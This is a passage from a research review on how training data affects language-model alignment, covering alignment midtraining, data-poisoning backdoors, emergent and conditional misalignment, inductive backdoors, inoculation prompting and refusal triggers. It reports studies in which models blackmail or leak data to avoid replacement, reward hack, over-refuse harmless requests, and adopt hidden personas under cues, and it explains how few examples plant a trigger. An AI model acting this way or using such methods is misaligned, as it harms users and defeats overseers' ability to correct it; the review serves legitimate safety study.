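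The models then answered questions that each described a dilemma with two options. In the misaligned option, the AI typically does something that would serve many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts about AI safety. The post-trained models also received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

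| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 34% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 28% |
| Added safe choices, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Added safe choices, at the end only | 1% | 9% |
| Added misaligned choices, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Added misaligned choices, at the end only | 74% | 43% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the benefit persisted after post-training. Models given safe choices ended up equally well aligned in the "throughout" and "at the end only" versions, though the latter used only about a tenth as much of this data. In those versions, the documents made up half of a final stage of 1 billion tokens.

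These questions closely matched the training documents, because the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents for each question and each kind of choice. They wrote none for another 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook. Documents about safe choices still cut misaligned answers on these from 40% to 6%, so the models had not just memorised answers. But the new questions had the same two-option form and covered similar risks. Stories about friendly AIs in low-stakes situations changed the answers much less, which suggests that close similarity between documents and tests matters.

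Documents about misaligned AIs, when spread throughout training, made the model somewhat worse at first, but after post-training it made fewer misaligned choices than the model with no added documents (21% against 34%). The researchers cite other work suggesting that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Misaligned choices had already begun to fall during midtraining, while the model was still training on the same share of misaligned documents. And when the documents came only at the end, the model stayed worse than the one without them. With one training run for each version, chance is hard to rule out. At the least, planting examples of bad AI behaviour is an unreliable way to produce a badly behaved model.

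The researchers also fine-tuned the finished models on 1.9 million conversations about Python and multiple-choice questions. Afterward, the models made misaligned choices about as often as they had after post-training. This counts against the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe, at least for harmless training of this kind. But after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, every version gave broadly misaligned answers, including the one trained on documents about safe choices.

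### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a larger model with a more modern training process. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about safe choices, roughly 340 million tokens, a second on the same number of documents about misaligned choices, and a third on neither set. All three copies then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. None had any safety training, which could have hidden or reinforced the documents' effect.

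On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions. On conversational tests, which included deception and compliance with OpenAI's own rules for its models, the two kinds of document mostly produced similar scores. On tests of agents, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether a model will cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

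Models trained on either set of documents were at least as well aligned as the untreated copy on every conversational test. On the test of concern for human well-being, the documents about misaligned AIs helped more than those about aligned ones. OpenAI tentatively suggests that either kind of document makes the subject of alignment more prominent in the model, which could help it learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. Alignment did improve during that stage on all but one of the conversational tests, and the change was larger than any difference between the two kinds of document.

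The result is a serious problem for the idea that a model simply acts out what it has read about AIs. It doesn't refute *Alignment Pretraining*, whose strongest effects also appeared on questions close to the documents. OpenAI's experiment differed from that paper's in the model, the amount of text, the post-training and the tests, and OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### Midtraining on a model specification

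A developer can also use documents to explain how the model should interpret its later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) note that training on example answers has a weakness because many different principles can fit the same examples. They therefore trained models on documents discussing a model specification, the developer's written statement of how its model should behave, before fine-tuning them.

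In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on documents based on different specifications. One specification attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations expressing these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy also preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the fine-tuning examples were the same, the documents must have determined what the models generalised from them.

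The researchers then tried the method on a more realistic danger. In their test, a model managing a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The specification explained why a model should not let self-preservation distort its judgment. Fine-tuning used only short conversations with no tools. Documents and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither step alone lowered the rates as much, and fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning, but without documents, left them at 48% and 14%.

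Models without the documents also needed 10 to 60 times as many fine-tuning examples to match the results, depending on the model and on whether the examples included reasoning. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents. The documents may therefore matter most when demonstrations are scarce, and heavy post-training could make them unnecessary.

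Giving reasons for the rules also helped. When Li and colleagues used a specification containing only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action at a rate of 20%. The rate fell to 12% when they added more detailed rules and to 2% when they explained the values behind the existing ones. An attacker who only wants a model to produce one command after one cue doesn't need such explanations.

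### Trait training at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has used similar documents in training Claude. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's name for its model specification, with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on this combination reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a test where a model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. They report that such gains lasted through reinforcement learning, during which alignment improved further. Alignment also improved in models trained without the documents, which suggests that this reinforcement learning pushed behaviour in the same direction as the documents.

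In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described an attempt to train Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of good traits. They trained it first on documents about a Gemini with those traits, then on conversations that showed the traits. They used four tests that differed from the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client had delusions and pressed it to agree. The conversations improved results on all four tests. The documents helped on most, often adding to the effect of the conversations.

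The team took many weeks to get the documents to work. Early versions badly damaged the model's general abilities, and the researchers suspect that starting from a pretrained model rather than a post-trained one helped prevent this. The early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

To teach the model when to ask for clarification, the team generated conversations in which the user's question was vague and the model asked what the user meant. The model then asked for clarification about everything, even "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but nearly all had the same shape. The team explained that too much data of the form "if X then Y" teaches a model to "always do Y". Someone studying backdoor attacks would call this leakage. In response, the team built a tool that searches a dataset for overused patterns before training, and mixed in ordinary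 conversations because the synthetic ones covered too few kinds of request.

### Conflicting examples

In most of the studies above, the training that followed the documents either agreed with them or covered another subject. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the later examples conflict with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about a charter that sets fair rules for assigning crews and ignores price, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew.

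All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. On new cases where the motives conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had first been trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. If it had been trained on profit documents instead, it took the profitable option 92% of the time. These results agree with the cheese experiment, at a much larger scale.

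The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the assistant acted on the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. The effect appeared across model sizes and amounts of midtraining.

The shared training objective makes this less surprising than the 2% suggests. Let *q* be the probability that the charter model follows the charter when the motives conflict. The 8,028 remaining examples fit both motives, so their loss doesn't depend on *q*. The 164 conflicting examples add a loss of

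$$-164\,\ln(1-q),$$

which is smallest when *q* = 0. More ambiguous examples would not move that minimum. The conflicting examples are only a small share of the data, but they are all of the data that bears on the choice between motives.

The documents also gave limited help with rules that fine-tuning left out. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the models learned those five equally well with or without the charter documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, while the rates for Gemma 3 27B were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with descriptions of the same length. Statements thus did worse here than text with demonstrations, the reverse of the result for the agent backdoor. This may be because the backdoor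 documents contain the exact command, while a charter clause is a principle that the model has to apply to a list of crews.

A smaller experiment also found that a value taught by documents can fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents linking concern for animals to good outcomes. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a copy trained on questions and answers. After fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, the models scored 52.2% and 51.7%, respectively. The gap closed partly because the second model's score rose, but the first model's score still fell by about 25 points.

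### A narrow rule and a broad disposition

The table brings together what remained after later training.

| Study | Intended behaviour | Tokens of documents | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | One command after one cue | About 100 million | Command in 50.9% of triggered attempts (4B, file path) |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Safe choices in AI dilemmas | 0.5 to 5.5 billion | 9% to 14% misaligned choices, against 34% |
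| OpenAI | The same | 340 million | Small gain on similar questions, none on agent tests |
| Baines and colleagues | Following a charter | 190 million | 90% compliance, or 13% after conflicting examples |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Concern for animals | 5 million | No lead over chat-style data |

The studies use very different standards for success, so their results don't by themselves show that harmful rules last and good values fade. An attacker can be satisfied if a command appears in half of all attempts, or even in one of 32, while a developer would consider safety training a failure if the model followed the rule only half the time. The tests also differ in breadth. The attack's test prompts used new topics and file paths, but the target response was always the same command, whereas OpenAI tested for good behaviour in situations quite unlike those in the documents. On questions close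 to the documents, some of the broad disposition survived in OpenAI's study too.

The amount of data explains little of the pattern across studies. The backdoor was planted with fewer tokens than the dispositions that faded in OpenAI's tests. Within a study, quantity can matter a lot. Cutting the planted share from 0.1% to 0.01% reduced the rare-string attack's success rate in 32 tries from 20.0% to 0.8%. But in the experiments by Baines and colleagues, which used up to 1 billion tokens, the mix of fine-tuning examples had more influence than the quantity of documents.

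Training stage is a better candidate for explaining the different results, though the evidence is indirect. Documents added at the very end of pretraining worked as well as documents spread throughout it, so early exposure isn't necessary. The effect may instead depend on whether the documents come before or after the model is trained as an assistant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added theirs to an instruction-tuned model, and they suspect this is why their effect faded while the one in *Alignment Pretraining* did not. Google DeepMind's preference for starting from a pretrained model fits this explanation. But OpenAI also added its documents before assistant training, and its effect did not carry over to agents.

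A rule tied to a specific cue could survive later training because the later data rarely contains that cue, as researchers have proposed for other backdoors. Clean post-training data lacks the trigger, so models with and without the backdoor fit it equally well, as with the ambiguous examples in the voyage experiment. If this explanation is right, training on 164 examples that pair the trigger with a normal response might remove the agent backdoor, much as training on a known trigger did for Huang and colleagues.

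Rarity alone can't be the answer, however, because the rare string was the more unusual of the two triggers and its backdoor was far weaker. The test prompts may explain the difference. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is normal. The researchers excluded such requests when testing the rare string, so the command had to interrupt an unrelated task. A planted behaviour seems to appear more readily where it resembles what the model would do anyway. The loss of concern for animals after unrelated fine-tuning is further evidence that a behaviour can fade even when later data doesn't mention it.

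Reinforcement learning could also explain part of the conflict, because it may directly change a broad disposition without affecting a narrow rule. The 200 tasks used for the backdoored agents did not reward or punish responses to the trigger. In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning changed how all three models behaved on the conversational tests, whichever documents they had trained on. At Anthropic, it improved alignment with or without documents. These results suggest that a disposition survives when the rewards reinforce it, and that it then becomes hard to tell that the disposition came from documents.

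Rewards can shift a model's disposition even when they don't favour one motive over another. Baines and colleagues rewarded a Gemma 4 model for correctly assigning crews to voyages where following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. After supervised fine-tuning on such cases, models trained on charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than models without them. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both groups mostly chose profit. This may be because picking the cheapest crew is simpler than applying the charter's seven clauses and earns the same reward.

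The evidence best supports the view that a behaviour learned from documents lasts when later training neither contradicts it nor rewards an easier substitute, and that it shows up most clearly in situations that resemble the documents. An attacker's fixed command meets both conditions almost by design, but a broad disposition meets them only if the developer arranges the rest of training to support it, as Li and colleagues did with their fine-tuning conversations. Planting a narrow safe rule and a broad harmful disposition in the same training process would show whether the purpose of the behaviour matters at all, but no one has yet done this.

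A model can lose the behaviour and keep the knowledge. In the reinforcement learning experiment, models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. The charter model with 164 conflicting examples still knew the clauses, and it said it preferred rules to profit about as often as the model without those examples. A developer who only asked the two models about their values would have found almost no difference between them.

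## Tests of behaviour outside the training context

Developers want some trained behaviours to extend beyond the training data. For example, a model should refuse harmful requests it wasn't trained on, whatever their language or format. Other behaviours should stay in the setting where the model learned them. Training loss can't show whether a behaviour extends as far as the trainer intended and no further, because every training example comes from inside the training context. Researchers therefore have to test models on prompts from outside it. Since 2025, they have found behaviours that extend much further than anyone intended and behaviours that depend on cues nobody chose.

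### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the answers contained security holes that users had not requested and were not told about. Afterwards the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces a broad range of bad behaviour that was not in the training data.

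Two comparison datasets narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Betley and colleagues suggested that such a request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write the code.

The misalignment caused by training on insecure code depended on context from the start. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4o trained on such code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts evoked a coding task.

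Researchers disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. A popular explanation is that fine-tuning gives the model a malicious persona that would hand over unsafe code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues against treating the model like a person and for explaining the effect as ordinary generalisation from data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions.

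*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on whether the effect is robust at all. The researchers reproduced emergent misalignment, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. But this quick recovery depended largely on differences in response length between the datasets. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Small differences between datasets can therefore be mistaken for lasting changes in a model's character or for a successful repair.

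### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

A dataset can have harmful effects even when no single example in it is harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds, using 208 outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then took on a 19th-century persona when answering questions unrelated to birds.

Another dataset contained 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The researchers attached the same unusual formatting instruction to all 90 and added 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 answers is harmless by itself, so a filter that inspects examples one at a time would not flag any of them. On ordinary prompts, the resulting model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. When a prompt contained the formatting instruction, the model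 adopted the Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

The paper also introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising, without training examples of either. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When a prompt then stated that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot. An auditor could find an ordinary backdoor's trigger in the training data, but with an inductive backdoor the data contains only the facts from which the model inferred the trigger.

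Ordinary data can strengthen such a persona. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests to name a bird, each containing the same user name and answered with an outdated bird name. At most 10% of the model's answers to that user showed the 19th-century persona. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the share rose to 71.9% for that user but stayed low for others.

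### Poison in the fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether diluting bad data with good data prevents emergent misalignment, as earlier work had proposed. They generated recipes for 3,000 fish dishes, each with a deliberately poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of these in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

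The test questions came in pairs, one ordinary and one that mentioned fish or the sea. The table shows how often GPT-4o, trained on 20% poisonous recipes, gave misaligned answers for three of the eight pairs.

| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (on a fishing trip) |
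| Inviting historical figures to dinner | 0% | 1.4% (to a seafood dinner) |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe. The training data fit a narrow rule (put poison in fish dishes) and a broader one (behave badly when fish come up) equally well. The model learned some of the broader rule, so both the trigger and the payload spread beyond the recipes. The rates are low, and these three pairs are a selection. But no ordinary question produced a misaligned answer at any of the three mixtures, and the model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer running the usual tests would have found nothing wrong.

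Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It has the structure of a backdoor, although nobody chose the trigger.

### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

The good and bad recipes differed only in the fish. The next experiment mixed two kinds of data with almost nothing in common, the original insecure code and helpful answers to everyday requests. The researchers then tested each model with and without a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as Python text.

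| Model | No system prompt, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Mixing a small share of ordinary conversation into the training data was enough to make the models look safe without the coding prompt. With the coding prompt, though, cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% hardly reduced GPT-4o's misalignment. The model could tell the two kinds of data apart by their format and fit both.

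The averages also hide irregular behaviour on individual questions. On some, triggered misalignment peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell as the share of insecure code rose further. The researchers trained six models at three of the mixtures to check whether these peaks were noise, and found that they were too large to be.

Training on the good data afterwards worked far better than mixing it in. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. They accurately describe this as a failure to eliminate conditional misalignment, but the remainder is tiny. It amounts to about ten of 2,400 answers (100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models), concentrated in two of the questions.

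The difference probably arose because nothing in the second stage maintained the bad behaviour. In a mixture, the insecure examples keep reinforcing it until training ends. When training on harmless data came as a separate stage, it weakened the behaviour even though that data never contained the cue, as also happened with the coding agents of Zhan and colleagues.

### Safety training that works only in conversation

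Separate safety training does not always generalise so widely. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking, or earning high scores in training by cheating on the task. This made the models broadly misaligned. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using human feedback on prompts that looked like conversations.

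The misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled the conversations in the safety data, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. Nobody designed it, unlike the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. The safety data covered only conversations, and the model's good behaviour was mostly limited to that format.

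The result directly supports the prediction that ordinary tests miss the conditions on which safe behaviour depends. It also identifies a condition that developers can check. They cannot try every possible string of characters, but they can test a model both in conversation and as an agent.

### Inoculation prompting

Another way to limit the spread of bad behaviour is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or excuses the behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious. When tested without that prompt, the trained models showed no emergent misalignment.

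Wichers and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, sketch a theory of why this works. In simplified form, let $T^*$ be the level of a bad trait that fits the training data. Let $t_s$ be the level the model already shows under the inoculation prompt, and $t_0$ the level it shows without it. Training has to change the trait by $T^* - t_s$ under the prompt. If a share *g* of that change carries over to ordinary prompts, the level in normal use is

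$$t_0 + g\,(T^* - t_s).$$

Suppose $T^* = 1$, $t_0 = 0$ and half of the change carries over to normal use. A prompt that elicits none of the trait before training leaves the trait at 0.5 in normal use, while one that already elicits it at 0.9 leaves it at only 0.05. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts which elicit the bad behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards.

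The same reasoning explains how the prompt becomes a trigger. When the prompt is present, the trait ends at $T^*$, because every bad example in the data contains the prompt and nothing teaches the model to behave well under it. Like an attacker, the developer puts a cue in front of each bad example, and then relies on the cue never appearing again. BackdoorAlign does the reverse, tying refusals to a secret prompt and supplying that prompt with every query.

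Prompts other than the exact one used in training can also set off the behaviour, so developers can't prevent it just by keeping that prompt secret or blocking it. Tan and colleagues found that system prompts about writing code, even secure code, brought back some misalignment in their inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues got the same effect from prompts that asked the model to be truth-seeking or direct and honest. These prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

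They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona, with a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters in role play. When tested with the formatting instruction that normally triggers the persona, the model trained without inoculation gave Hitler's name as its own 31% of the time, while seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. Adding the inoculation prompt to the test raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some models, prompts that shared a few words with it had a similar effect, as did prompts that told the model never to adopt such characters. Results varied greatly between training runs, from 0% to 90% for one prompt. When they used a different inoculation prompt in training, the persona returned only under prompts very similar to it.

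Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) independently confirm the pattern in *Inoculation Adapters*. They tested three inoculated models with system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, reused its keywords in a harmless sense or referred to the subject of the training data. All four kinds of prompt revived the unwanted trait.

Their alternative replaces the prompt with an adapter. They train the adapter on the bad trait alone, attach it unchanged while the model learns the intended task, and discard it before release. Since the cue is a set of weights instead of words, no user can type it. The researchers found no new triggers with the basic version, either with their own prompts or with an automated search. But it retained less of the desired behaviour than inoculation prompting, and two variants that retained more brought back some of the triggers.

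### Ordinary examples that sharpen the trigger

Developers would normally use an inoculation prompt only on suspect data, alongside plenty of ordinary examples. Clarke and colleagues tested this combination by training Qwen3-8B on a mix of cheating on small tasks, always under an inoculation prompt, and normal answers under a standard assistant prompt. They varied the share of normal answers but kept the total at 970 examples.

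| Training data | Misaligned under the inoculation prompt | Misaligned under the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% | near the same level |
| Cheating examples only | 6.7% | near the same level |
| 20% cheating, 80% normal | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The mixture contained a fifth as many bad examples and produced more than twice as much misalignment under the prompt. As with the German number lists, the contrast with normal examples tied the behaviour to its cue. The normal examples' resemblance to the cheating ones mattered, since replacing them with school mathematics problems gave a rate of only 6.0%. These figures come from one small model and are each run's highest rate under the prompt during training, so they may overstate how misaligned a finished model would be. Still, a developer who tested the inoculated data separately and found it harmless could be wrong about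 its effect in the full training set.

### The model's own answers and written reasoning

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. They measured this without the inoculation prompt, so the figure doesn't show how the models behave when something resembling the prompt appears. But their training also differed from the experiments above, because it used reinforcement learning on answers the models had generated themselves, with written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether either feature helps.

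GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each gave obviously false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, and GPT-4.1 was then fine-tuned on each set of answers. With the prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under two related prompts, one harmless and one with the opposite meaning. This fits the theory, because a model's own answers are already close to what it would say under the prompt, so training has little to change. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited substantially from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B didn't.

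Written reasoning also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Qwen's false answers was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 3.1% when Qwen had reasoned before answering and the training data included that reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think the reasoning gives the model an innocent explanation for the false answers, such as the user wanting them. However, the rate was still only 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept the final answers and empty reasoning tags. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the content of the reasoning, perhaps the format or the kind of answer Qwen writes after thinking.

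### Accidental cues in developers' own data

All these experiments started with bad examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show that well-intended data also makes a model's behaviour depend on conditions that developers didn't plan. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. Each collection also has its own patterns of wording and format, which can become cues for that behaviour.

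To find such cues, the researchers wrote a program that searches for prompts that make a model apply a normal behaviour in the wrong context. One language model writes test prompts from combinations of features, such as formal wording or a financial topic, and another scores the responses. The program then favours the features that led to the worst responses. The search found failures in every model they tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected correct sums and then gave the same sums as corrections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that mentioned vouchers and invoices, treating it as attempted financial crime. Because the search looks for the worst cases, its success rates are a poor guide to how often users would meet these failures.

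The causes are easier to establish in Tülu 3 because its training data is public. One collection in that data teaches the model to correct false assumptions. About 250 examples in the collection ask when a famous person invented something they did not invent, and the answer rejects the claim. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format, so it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Another 220 examples, out of 940,000, teach the model that the research institute Ai2 created it. The model sometimes also credits Ai2 with other companies' models.

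These counts are close to the 250 planted documents that were enough to install a backdoor in pretraining. The match is a coincidence, since the behaviours and training stages differ. But Tülu 3 is evidence that a developer can install an unwanted condition by mistake with about as few examples as an attacker needs.

Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training new models on altered data. Removing the false-invention examples made the models reject fewer true claims, and so did adding true claims in the same format with helpful answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some accidental behaviours and weakened others, but did not generally remove them. The behaviours appeared in all three sizes of Tülu 3, up to 405 billion parameters.

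Careful reading of training data may not reveal how it will change a model's behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets, each of which causes a behaviour that seems unrelated to its contents. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets correctly named a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was correct in 86%, though in many of those trials it named the same common side effect, resistance to being shut down.

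The researchers searched for data with surprising effects, so these datasets can't show how common such effects are in practice. Many of the effects are also modest, and some did not recur when the researchers trained again. But 72% of the datasets produced their side effect in all five other models tested, which suggests that the cause lies mostly in the data. In a real case, Anthropic found that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

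### Refusal triggers

Safety data also contains accidental cues, because harmful requests usually include a good deal of harmless language. Someone who wants help faking customer testimonials may ask politely, mention making a video and talk about promoting a product. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model learns to associate all of the request's wording with refusing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the harmless part of this wording a refusal trigger in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

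To isolate these triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, removing the harmful intent and keeping everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then made three more versions of each request, each less similar to the original. The table shows the share of these harmless requests refused by a version of Llama 3 8B from which others had previously removed refusal behaviour. In the last column, the training objective gives most of its weight to ordinary examples.

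| Test requests | Before safety training | Safety examples only | Safety and ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general topic left | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When the training data included ordinary examples, the model refused harmless requests less often as they became less like that data. A model that recognised only harm would have refused none of these requests, and one that refused everything would show no decline. The model seems to have learned some mixture of the harm and the context in which it usually appeared. In backdoor terms, this is leakage from a trigger that the developer never separated from its context.

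The explanation suggests training the model to answer the rewritten requests as a remedy. Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless examples made this way with about 22,000 from Alpaca, the general instruction dataset.

| Test on Llama 3 8B | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
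| Refusals of school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did much better with about a ninetieth of the data. The comparison probably overstates their advantage, since no developer would release a model that refuses nearly all school mathematics, and a better-tuned mixture with general examples might have closed part of the gap. The study also counted refusals by keyword. Even the improved model refused most of the requests that only sound harmful, and it answered more of the truly harmful ones. The matched examples weakened the unplanned condition but did not teach the model to distinguish reliably between harmful and harmless requests.

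### Which data weakens an unplanned condition

Safety training can therefore leave harmful behaviour that a cue still triggers, as when models behaved well in conversation and badly as agents. It can also teach models to refuse in response to wording that is unrelated to harm. In both cases, the training examples shared a feature that the trainer did not intend to matter.

More varied data is the obvious remedy, and it helped in experiments by Murray and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues. But in experiments by Clarke and colleagues it created a trigger, and in the insecure-code mixtures it hid the misalignment without removing much of it.

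Variety in the added examples helps when it breaks the link between the accidental cue and the behaviour. True claims in the false-invention format and harmless requests that keep the wording of harmful ones pair the cue with normal behaviour, and they weakened the condition. Safe recipes without fish, everyday conversations without code and normal answers without the inoculation prompt all lack the cue, so they could only sharpen the contrast, which can do harm by making the link easier to see.

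No experiment here tested that rule directly. A simple test would repeat the fish recipes, adding ordinary conversations about fishing in one case and an equal amount about road trips in the other. If the rule holds, only the fishing conversations should remove the misaligned answers on fishing trips.

The evidence that explaining the reasons for a behaviour helps is weaker. When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code requested for teaching, it showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but the rate was 7.1% when the question stated a similar teaching purpose. Dubiński and colleagues report rates of up to 31% for the same code under a fixed prompt about malice. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the teaching requests were both more varied and more innocent than the fixed prompt, and the models trained for different lengths of time. In the reasoning experiment,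 the content of the reasoning explains at most the drop from 6.3% to 3.1%. Model specification midtraining gives separate support, since models misread their rules less often when the documents explained the values behind them.

A developer has to identify a cue before adding examples that contain it. This is fairly easy for refusals, because the harmful requests are in the developer's own safety data and a language model can remove the harmful content from them. When bad behaviour entered the data unnoticed, or an attacker planted a backdoor, the developer knows neither the examples nor the cue.

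## Measurements inside the models

Tests of behaviour show what a model does when a cue appears, but not how it gets from the cue to the answer. Anyone with the weights can examine the steps in between and check whether planted and intended behaviours look alike. A small part of the network could control each behaviour, and both could reuse circuits (groups of components) that the model had already developed for something else. A much stronger claim is that they are the same kind of object, so that an expert who saw only the network could not tell a backdoor from a refusal.

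### How researchers find a direction

A model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that represents what the model has computed so far. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP then transforms each token's activation separately.

To see how harmful requests differ from harmless ones, researchers run both through the model, record the activation at one layer and one token, and subtract the averages:

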